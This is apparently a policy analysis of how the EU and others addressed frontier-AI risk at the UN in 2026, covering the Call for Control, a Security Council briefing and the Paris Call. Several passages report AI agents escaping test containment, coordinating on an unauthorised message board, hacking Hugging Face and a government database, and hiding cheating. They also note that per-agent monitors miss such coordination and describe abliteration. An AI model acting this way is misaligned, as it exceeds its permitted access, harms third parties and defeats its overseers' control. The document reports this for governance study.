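People inside the AI companies also raised the alarm. In early September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of development. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reported that several heads of large AI companies wanted development to slow down, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman fully supported Anthropic's Dario Amodei on this.

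Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the warnings about AI to three heads of military companies saying they were losing control of what they made. In that case, he argued, the government would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported the remark on 16 September, adding that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad and ready to discuss AI at the General Assembly. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call five days later, as national leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly's opening week.

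### What the leaders asked for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has fewer than 250 words before the signatures. The leaders begin with the benefits of AI, then warn that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security" if nobody manages them properly. They describe the summer's incidents without naming OpenAI or Anthropic, and insist that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

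The call is clearly grade 2 on the four-grade scale. The leaders name frontier models and describe two of their typical dangers, but they do not use the terms "general-purpose AI" or "systemic risk". They also leave out the other two subjects in the Code, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation. They want AI to comply with international law but do not mention human rights, which EU speakers at the UN hardly ever omit.

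The leaders want companies to have transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want qualified evaluators to have enough access to a model to assess its risks. The AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially and to assess their dangers from development onwards. It does not require every provider to hire an outside evaluator, though the Code of Practice expects its signatories to do so in many cases. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it itself, but it can choose when to do so. The Call therefore goes somewhat further than the Act on independent evaluation. All 27 EU governments had agreed to a similar idea in May, when their delegation told the UN that trust could not rest on companies' self-assessment alone.

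The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies. A company can require its own staff to test its models, but only a law can require its competitors to do the same, and the leaders did not ask any government to pass one. The EU already has such a law, but most of the other signatories would have to write new rules to make testing mandatory.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so testing before release would not have prevented the break-in. Containment failed, and none of the requests mentions it, though a company could include it in its safety protocols. The AI Act comes closer to addressing containment by requiring adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure. That requirement may not cover every test, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release.

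The Call asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in all regions access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The EU is a regional organisation, so Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed a request partly addressed to the EU.

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The leaders also want governments to share these reports with one another. If a model broke into a hospital network in Kenya, for example, officials in Nairobi could learn from Brussels that the same model had done something similar in Europe. This would be a concrete form of the "timely information-sharing" that the Commission's Roberto Viola had mentioned in Geneva.

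Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, which the Call does not define. If a model breaks into a company's systems and copies some files, the incident may not clearly meet the AI Act's definition, which mostly requires serious harm or disruption. A common reporting system built on the EU's definition could therefore miss incidents like the ones that prompted the Call.

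The promise of expertise for all regions comes from the UN's language on capacity-building, and the AI Act's systemic-risk duties contain nothing like it. The leaders connected this promise with frontier safety. A government that cannot evaluate a model has to trust the developer or another government, so access to evaluators is both development aid and a safety measure. The leaders also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits of AI.

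In their boldest request, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. No EU speaker proposed a new institution for frontier AI in the seven speeches between September 2025 and July 2026.

The thresholds resemble those that ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 had planned to define. If governments agreed, for example, that a model crosses a threshold when it can break into well-defended networks without human help, the institution would convene them to discuss any new model that tests showed could do this. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold takes on legal duties, whereas the Call provides only for a meeting. The Call leaves open who would run the tests, whether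 a developer would have to report the results, and what governments could decide when they met.

Even so, such an institution would fill a gap in the UN's arrangements. The Scientific Panel cannot prescribe a threshold, and the Global Dialogue meets only once a year. An institution able to convene governments at short notice could respond to a new model soon after it appeared.

Some reports made the proposal sound more definite or more severe than it is. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) put a "UN-backed body" in its headline, but the leaders only asked UN members to explore an international institution and did not say it should belong to the UN. In the Norwegian summary that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduced, the institution summons states that cross the limits, as if governments would have to answer for an offence. In the English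 text, it convenes states when thresholds are crossed, and Stubb explained that these are thresholds for AI performance.

Stubb also went further than the Call, under which UN members need only explore the idea of institutions with these powers. In the press release for the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he urged them to act so that the world would have such institutions.

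### Who signed

The call's signatories represent 20 countries, the number given in the Finnish press release, although early reports said 21 or 22. The official list and the one from the Norwegian prime minister's office have the same 22 names, but these include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as von der Leyen, who does not represent a country. Counting every name as a country gives 22, and excluding only von der Leyen gives 21. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission.

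| Group | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| EU members (8) | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Members of the Group of 77 (5) | Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates |
| Other countries (7) | Australia, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| EU institutions (1) | European Commission |

Most of the signatories are presidents or heads of government. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

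Nineteen EU members did not sign the call: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. In 2023, all of them had approved the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm.

Their absence is only weak evidence that they disagreed with the Call. The Bletchley text went through the Council, where every government had to respond. Støre and Stubb collected signatures from individual leaders, apparently quickly, and may not have approached all 27. But they probably did approach their neighbours. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed, and the other two, Sweden and Lithuania, are EU members. Nothing on record explains why those two did not sign.

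Five of the signatories belong to the Group of 77. Three of them, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are rich, so Kenya and South Africa are the only poorer members of the group that signed. No country in Latin America or South Asia signed. The signatures are therefore a narrow basis for judging what developing countries think of frontier-risk language.

Ten of the 20 countries on the list had attended the Bletchley summit. Those that had not included Finland, Norway, South Africa and Kazakhstan. None of the four countries that had hosted or co-hosted the AI summits (the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India) signed at the launch.

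### What the Commission's signature commits

Von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, not on behalf of the European Union. A signature for the EU, like those on the summit declarations, would have needed the approval of all 27 member governments. Nineteen of them did not sign the call, so her signature cannot be taken as theirs.

The signature does not change the AI Act, create a new duty for companies or oblige the EU to support a new institution. It also does not let the EU delegation in New York present the Call as a common position, because that would need the consent of the governments that did not sign. If a country proposed the institution in the General Assembly, each member state would decide for itself how to vote.

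The Commission did make a political commitment, though, and it has more means of acting on it than most signatories. Its AI Office already receives incident reports and belongs to the network of safety institutes, so the Commission could begin to coordinate standards and seek arrangements for sharing incident reports without waiting for the UN. According to the German Marshall Fund, a Commission action plan of July 2026 already aimed to strengthen evaluation and create structured, secure access to advanced AI systems. If the Commission argued against independent evaluation or shared reporting in later negotiations, other governments could remind it of what its president had signed.

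Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* describes the Call as a declaration issued by Stubb's office on the margins of the General Assembly. It is not a UN text, since the Assembly did not negotiate it or vote on it. The 20 countries are about a tenth of the UN's membership. To turn the Call's last request into a UN decision, a member state would have to table a draft resolution and win over many of the others.

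The Call is therefore good evidence of what the Commission and eight governments were prepared to say about frontier AI outside the EU's agreed position. Because those governments also help shape EU statements, it weakens the theory that all of Europe wanted to keep the subject away from the UN. It does not show whether the eight had pressed for similar wording in the EU's own speeches, or which governments might have resisted it.

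### Criticisms and replies

The Call is not binding, and it has no deadline or procedure for checking compliance. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked what a call would change, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded that the question was fair. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research while its consequences were global.

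That is a good reason to try diplomacy, but it is not evidence that the Call will influence the companies. The EU signatories could give a stronger answer than Micaelsen did, because the AI Act also binds foreign companies. Part of what the leaders requested is therefore already enforceable in a large market, though no such law supports the proposed institution.

The most damaging criticism is that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, as Stanciuc noted. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the summer's incidents, are both American, so the government with the most direct authority over them had not signed. The head of the US delegation had rejected global governance of AI outright at the New Delhi summit in February, which makes American support for a new institution unlikely. Without the United States and China, an institution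 could still set standards and compare tests, but it would find it very hard to verify anything inside the leading laboratories.

The leaders left room for both countries to join. The Call remains open for other leaders to endorse, and it does not criticise any government. It also welcomes "recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies without naming them. These could include the voluntary American framework for secure deployment that the German Marshall Fund describes alongside the Commission's action plan. If so, the phrase may have been a gesture towards Washington. Leaving the initiatives unnamed also makes it harder to tell what the signatories support.

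Le Monde Informatique also stressed, in an article about France's absence, that not signing is different from opposing. France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented when the article appeared. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. A government with its own plans may prefer not to join another initiative, even if it agrees with most of the text.

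One could also object that the leaders asked for less than several heads of frontier AI companies, who wanted development to slow down. The Call does not request a pause or a slowdown. Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control, but the text does not include this. Stubb presented cooperation as the alternative to competing or withdrawing. Fewer countries might have signed a demand to slow down, since many of the 20 hope to gain economically from AI.

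France's conduct supports the view that its absence was not a rejection. It held the presidency of the Security Council that month and, two days after the launch, brought the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic before the Council. In November it hosted its own declaration, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global". President Emmanuel Macron also secured promises from AI companies in the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked any means of enforcement. Micaelsen had faced much the same objection over the Call for Control.

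## The Security Council meeting of September 2026 and the months after it

The 15-member Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel cannot. France held the Council's rotating monthly presidency in September 2026. On 23 September, two days after the launch of the Call for Control, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired a ministerial briefing on AI and international security. The Council had debated AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, a group that monitors the Council's work (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

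### France's case for a Council meeting

The Council's business is international peace and security, so France had to explain why a commercial technology belonged there. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarises the argument that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The Council already deals with the biological and chemical part of that problem. The ministers in Seoul had cited its resolution 1540 in 2024 when they warned about frontier models.

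Barrot's other argument was about models that act on their own. In the October account that Puel presented, he wrote that the summer's intrusions showed models acting outside the limits their designers had set, which made them a real threat. This argument is harder to fit into the Council's mandate, because an accident at a technology company does not obviously endanger peace between states. But according to the Center on International Cooperation, the Australian prime minister revealed on the day of the meeting that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. Governments had a much clearer reason to discuss such accidents with one another once an American company's system had entered another government's records.

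Choosing the Council also avoided a procedural objection that delegations can raise in the Dialogue, that biological or chemical weapons should be discussed in a security body.

According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Barrot told the other members that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. France's case is grade 2 on the four-grade scale because it links the most capable models to biological, chemical and cyber misuse. France also asked for more than the EU had in July, when the Commission's Roberto Viola wanted only information-sharing and preparedness. But Barrot was speaking for France, and the other 26 EU governments had not agreed to his statement.

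### What the four briefers wanted

France invited one scientist and three company heads to address the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their briefings.

| Briefer | Main worries | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
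| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Systems that developers cannot show to be safe and under human control | Common ways to measure capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, including for biological weapons, and loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, common tests, notice of serious incidents |
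| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, more open-source tools |

All four wanted developers or governments to share more about incidents. Delangue was the most specific. An agent trace records each step an AI agent took, and Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days when it reconstructed the July break-in. An outside investigator could use such a record to see where an agent departed from its instructions and which safeguard failed, without relying on the developer's summary.

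The EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so an EU speaker could have offered it as a partial template. The Act would not have settled Bengio's question of a common definition, though, because its own definition of a serious incident may not cover a case where a model escapes from a test and does little damage.

Bengio was the harshest of the four. He told ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks, changed their answers to hide cheating, and done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged a common suspicion that the companies' warnings are marketing, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. He also rejected the claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down, which they had said they would do if they could.

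According to Stanciuc, Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI. The AI Act does not go that far, since a provider can release a model without the Commission's permission. The Panel is barred from prescribing policy, so the call must have been Bengio's own and not a finding of its 40 members.

Altman and Amodei run companies whose models had caused the summer's incidents, and both could gain from common standards that their smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Their proposals therefore deserve caution, but their evidence of danger is no less useful, since companies rarely benefit from admitting that they might lose control of a product. Delangue accepted that his company had suffered a real attack but warned against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. He argued that treating AI as a person or a monster leads to bad decisions, and he saw a greater danger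 in the gap between a few companies or countries with powerful AI and everyone else.

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also mentions a warning that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Guatemala's foreign minister had raised self-improving AI in the Council a year earlier, but the EU's speaker had not done so then.

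### The answers of the United States and China

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He accepted that governments should talk about AI but warned that their dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was slightly milder than his outright rejection of global governance in New Delhi in February, and it left room for technical cooperation but not for Barrot's global mechanism. That morning, Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had drawn the same contrast between other leaders at the UN and the American president in its headline.

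China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation and for governments to give development and security equal weight. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites. The clearest difference is that China is comfortable with a larger role for the UN, while the United States is not. In 尚 and 谭's account, Fu spoke about the dangers of AI only in general terms, hoping that it will develop for the good of humanity. China's support for global governance of AI does not necessarily mean that it supports strict rules for frontier models.

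Russia's deputy ambassador put human control first among the ways to reduce risk, but said that each state should decide on such controls for itself, and that talks should be between governments and rest on consensus. So Russia and the United States both resisted an international authority, for different reasons, and each has a veto. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the position closest to France's. He wanted governments to make sure AI is safe and its makers are transparent, and argued that people would get the full benefit of AI only once regulation was in place.

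The meeting apparently produced no resolution or agreed statement. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and a statement by the Council's president needs all 15 members to agree. The United States and Russia opposed international control, so France had little chance of getting either with wording close to Barrot's speech. Governments cited the meeting in the Paris Call seven weeks later, but cited no text from it. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time.

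### Whether the EU spoke

Three other EU members, Denmark, Greece and Latvia, held elected seats on the Council. Denmark and Latvia, but not Greece, had just signed the Call for Control, so their leaders had publicly accepted the substance of France's warning. The only government speeches 尚 and 谭 reported were by the five permanent members. Denmark, Greece and Latvia had the right to speak, and probably did, but their remarks attracted little attention compared with those of the company heads and the great powers.

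The EU delegation probably did not speak. France convened a briefing, where the speakers are normally Council members and invited guests. The September 2025 meeting was an open debate, which many non-members also address. Its UN record lists António Costa, the President of the European Council, as speaking under Rule 39, which lets the Council invite people who can supply it with information.

The format does not fully explain why EU diplomacy had no evident voice of its own at the UN's most important meeting on frontier AI. Costa (2026), in *Remarks by President António Costa at the United Nations Security Council meeting*, addressed the Council on Ukraine the same day, so its members were willing to hear the EU on at least some subjects. The EU's treaty ties its appearances in the Council to a common position, and the EU has a detailed one on Ukraine. On frontier AI it had only the AI Act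 and a few cautious sentences from the summer, and 19 of its 27 governments had not signed the Call. France may have seen no need for an EU speaker, or the EU may not have had enough to say that all 27 would accept.

### Costa in the General Assembly

In the General Assembly that week, Costa did call for global rules on AI and a central role for the UN, much as he had asked in the Council a year earlier for the EU's regulatory ambition to be matched internationally. The call is grade 3 because global rules could cover hiring tools, deepfakes or frontier models, and a central UN role would not determine which.

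Costa's general wording is more striking because he spoke in the same week as the Call for Control and the Council meeting, when two EU institutions could have used the same language. Ursula von der Leyen could sign the Call on the Commission's authority alone, but Costa had less freedom to follow her because he chairs the 27 national leaders and represents their shared positions. Still, the EU was evidently willing to call for global AI rules, which went directly against the American position. Since disagreement with Washington over who should govern AI did not prevent that call, it is less likely to explain the EU's silence about frontier dangers.

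The EU also backs a group called Partners for Multilateralism, but there is no good evidence that AI safety is on its agenda. EEAS's *Declaration by the EU and its Member States* gives the EU's reasons for wanting such partners and commits the governments to building alliances and coalitions across regions in support of the UN. The governments' concerns include international law, human rights, development, UN reform and the payment of contributions on time. AI could come up through their promise to carry out the Pact for the Future and its annexes, which include the Global Digital Compact. That would bring in the Panel, the Dialogue and help with digital skills, but the Compact has no language on frontier models. A coalition formed to defend the UN as an institution might also avoid a subject on which its members disagree.

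### The Panel's brief and the American-Chinese deal

The Scientific Panel supplied some of the evidence for the Council meeting. As the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel published a thematic brief on AI agents and the risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the experts described how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face. A safeguard designed to watch one agent at a time can miss this kind of coordination.

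The Panel does not need governments' permission to publish such briefs, and it published this one within about two months of the break-in. A negotiated text would have taken far longer. The subject falls under loss of control, one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. In June the EU had suggested briefs on cybersecurity and on malicious use by non-state actors. The new brief clearly relates to cybersecurity, but it does not fit malicious use, which involves people who want to do harm, because OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to stay inside the test. The events of July are enough to explain the Panel's choice, so the brief is poor evidence that the EU's suggestions had any effect.

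Since September, EU diplomats have been able to cite a UN document about a real incident in support of rules for frontier models. Viola did not use the Panel's findings in July, when they were five days old and rested partly on laboratory tests. Leaving them out would have been harder to justify in the autumn.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, meanwhile reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow arrangement on AI incidents. The Center lists this arrangement, coalitions of like-minded states, and the UN's universal bodies as the three levels at which governments were now working. The arrangement fits the American position in the Council, since two governments can exchange warnings without creating a global authority. It also weakens the claim that Washington and Beijing would never cooperate on frontier safety.

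For everyone else the benefit is uncertain. If a Chinese or American model broke into European systems, a bilateral arrangement would not by itself entitle the EU to a warning. Providers must report incidents to the EU's AI Office, but only for models covered by the AI Act. Most UN members are outside the bilateral arrangement and receive no such reports. This gap is the practical argument for the shared reporting that Bengio, Altman and the signatories of the Call all wanted.

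### The Paris Call of 9 November

France continued its effort outside the UN. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. The Élysée published the resulting text as the Paris Call, and the Dutch government published it as the Paris Declaration.

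The official list on Government.nl has nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also has nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

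The Commission had signed the Call for Control in September, but neither it nor any other EU institution signed this one. Its absence may mean little, because the signatories were heads of state, heads of government and chief executives, and France may not have invited institutions to sign. Finland and the Netherlands are the only EU members that signed both texts. Counting France, nine of the 27 EU governments had now put their names to at least one of them.

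The Paris Call commits its signatories to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It singles out dangerous misuse in the cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. These are three of the four risks in the EU's Code (harmful manipulation is missing), so the text is at least grade 2. It uses the term "systemic risks" twice, once about harm that cascades from one system to another and once about the concerns of whistleblowers. The second use is close to the EU's meaning, since the whole text is about frontier models. But grade 2 is the safer reading, because nothing ties that use to the AI Act or to general-purpose AI as a legal category.

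| Subject | Paris Call | EU law and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | The Commission can demand access; the Code expects outside evaluators in many cases |
| Shutting a model down | Fail-safe mechanisms, including during training and internal use | Models that developers use only for research before release may fall outside the Act |
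| Incidents | Governments and companies align their categories and share timely reports | Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| Test results | Signatories publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format | Providers must document their evaluations for the regulator |
| Penalties | None | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

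The promise on shutdowns addresses the summer's incidents better than anything else in these texts. A shutdown mechanism that works during training and internal use might have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped during a test. The developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their files. But the developers also promised to preserve the benefits of such models for research and innovation.

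The safety group CeSIA had reason to complain that the Paris Call lacks enforcement. It has no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check compliance. Stanciuc points out another weakness, that it sets no shared limits on risk. Two and a half years after ministers in Seoul planned to define such thresholds, companies that sign in Paris still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Some of the promises are also weaker than they look. The parties recognise the value of better incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not commit to building one.

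France could reply that the signatories did not need to create every sanction from scratch. They committed to comply with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, and much of this is already binding law in the EU. But for general-purpose models, the competent authority in the EU is the Commission, not a national body, so the EU institution with the power to enforce these standards was not on the list. The reply is weakest for the parts of the Paris Call that go beyond EU law, such as shutdown mechanisms during internal use and the sharing of reports between governments, because these depend only on goodwill.

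### Two more Council debates under EU presidencies

Greece took over the Council's presidency in October and Latvia in November, so EU members chaired it for three months in a row. Both kept technology on its agenda. According to Baltic Takes' *"Time of empires is over," says Latvia* (2026), the two countries also set up an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security, which was to meet for the first time in November. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, said that international organisations could not keep up with AI, drones and robotics and needed to modernise quickly.

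The debates were about other dangers. In *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*, Pavļuta-Deslandes (2026) thanked Greece for a debate on 29 October about emerging technologies and maritime security. *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) presents new technologies and Ukraine as the country's two main subjects. The resulting debate on technology, held on 24 November, was about conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired it, according to his office's announcement, *TIEŠRAIDE* (Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, 2026).

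Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) lists drones, disinformation and AI that helps to choose targets among the changes the Council was considering. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told ambassadors that killer robots must have no place in the future. Speaking for the Red Cross, Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president* that no weapon or technology should take the conduct of war beyond human control. As in earlier UN debates on autonomous weapons, control here means that a person decides on the use of force, so such language does not by itself count as a concern about frontier risk.

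The expert group could be more useful. Its title is broad enough to include frontier models, and a small informal group can hear evidence on a subject without having to negotiate a text. Latvia has a seat until the end of 2027 and signed the Call for Control, so it has the opportunity and a stated reason to raise the subject. But the title is also broad enough that the group could spend all its time on drones, which are an immediate concern for Latvia because it borders Russia.

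### Guterres's deadline and the Assembly's autumn session

In September, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that in late November he urged all countries to agree within a year on an inclusive framework for managing the risks of AI, so that humanity keeps control of it. His term ends in December 2026, so pursuing the matter will fall to his successor, most naturally at the second Global Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact, both due in 2027.

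No EU institution appears to have replied by early December. The appeal is awkward to ignore because Costa had asked for global rules and a central UN role two months before. A serious answer would require the 27 governments to decide whether the framework should have special provisions for frontier models, as EU law does, or treat all AI alike.

In the Assembly's general debate that autumn, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. The UN identified control, accountability and fair access as the main themes. The count includes every mention of AI, so it does not measure how many speakers had frontier models in mind. No common EU statement or resolution on civilian AI from the session is known to name frontier models or their typical dangers. This finding is provisional because the Assembly usually adopts many of its committees' texts in the second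 half of December.

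## What frontier-risk language costs with developing countries

The EU may have a practical reason to be cautious about raising frontier AI risks at the UN. More than two thirds of the UN's members belong to the Group of 77 and China, and the EU needs their support, or at least their silence, for almost anything it wants the General Assembly to adopt. If those governments hear a warning about the most capable models as an argument for keeping AI away from them, the EU could lose support each time it gives one. Several of their ministers have voiced suspicions of this kind. But there is very little public evidence that the EU, or anyone else, has lost support this way.

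### What developing countries ask for

Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* cites a 2024 UN report, which found that 118 countries (about 61% of the UN's membership) belonged to none of the significant early initiatives to govern AI internationally. Seven countries, all of them developed, belonged to every one.

The Global Dialogue was open to all of them. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries that came to Geneva in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN report republished by allAfrica (2026). He presumably meant discussions outside the General Assembly, where every member could already help negotiate its AI resolutions. The co-chair from El Salvador described many governments as "eager to finally have a say" (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

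Developing countries also want the means to use and build AI. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China and asked for meaningful steps to reduce disparities in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills, CSIS reported. The day before, Algeria's foreign minister had told the Security Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A government without its own computing power can rent it from a foreign company, but the company then sets the price and terms.

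In the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this and ten other governments' positions. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both pointed out that the AI industry needs their minerals. The Congolese prime minister backed a fund for capacity-building and connected AI infrastructure with critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted more of the processing to take place in Africa.

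Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who briefed the Council in 2025, said that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. Her proposed remedies included open multilingual data sets and shared computing power for countries that would otherwise lack it (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

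Open models matter for a similar reason. A university or ministry can run one on its own machines and adapt it to local needs without a contract with the developer. The WSIS+20 outcome already supports access to them.

India wants more than access to AI, and its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. Brazil's position is less clear, because it joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks.

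Small island states put more weight on having a say in the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI will affect every state and "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

None of these requests conflicts in principle with concern about frontier risk. A country can want more computing power and also want developers to test their models. Any conflict comes from scarce negotiating time, mistrust, or safety measures that would actually restrict access.

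### What would count as evidence of a cost

A government that dislikes a clause in a UN text seldom has to vote against it. Its diplomats privately tell the facilitators that they cannot accept the clause, the facilitators remove it, and the Assembly adopts the rest by consensus. Outsiders see the resolution but no record of the objection. An experienced delegation may also foresee the objection and never propose the clause, which leaves even less evidence of the disagreement.

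Four kinds of evidence would be more visible.

| Evidence | What it would look like | What is known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vote | Developing countries oppose a text, or abstain, because of a clause on frontier models | No vote on such a clause |
| Deleted paragraph | Wording on severe risks disappears from a draft after the Group of 77 objects | "Capabilities" and "early warnings" went from the Panel's task in 2025; who asked for this is unknown |
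| Withdrawn co-sponsor | A country removes its name after such wording enters a draft | No known case |
| Statement after adoption | A country joins the consensus but objects to the wording on record | No known case from a developing country |

The empty rows are weak evidence that frontier-risk language loses no support among developing countries. No draft contained such a clause for them to vote against, and the American resolution of 2024 had no frontier wording that could have put off its sponsors. The deletions of 2025 come closest to a documented case of lost support, but the negotiators may just have returned to the wording of the Global Digital Compact.

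### The vote on the Panel's members

The Assembly did hold one recorded vote on civilian AI in this period. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. According to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, the majority included American allies in Europe and Asia, Russia, China and many developing countries.

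The United States had asked for the vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing a possible conflict of interest. The UN's account records no reasons from Paraguay or Tunisia.

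Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter", and Mexico said much the same. Only two developing countries had withheld support from a body whose mandate includes the risks of AI. If many developing countries saw the study of AI risks as a threat to their development, some would probably have said so then.

The vote is a poor test of frontier-risk language, though. Governments were voting on a list of names, under a mandate that does not mention frontier models, and the American objection had made the vote about the UN's role in AI. The vote also took place more than four months before the Panel published its warnings about loss of control and cyberattacks. A vote on whether to welcome those findings would have been a much better test.

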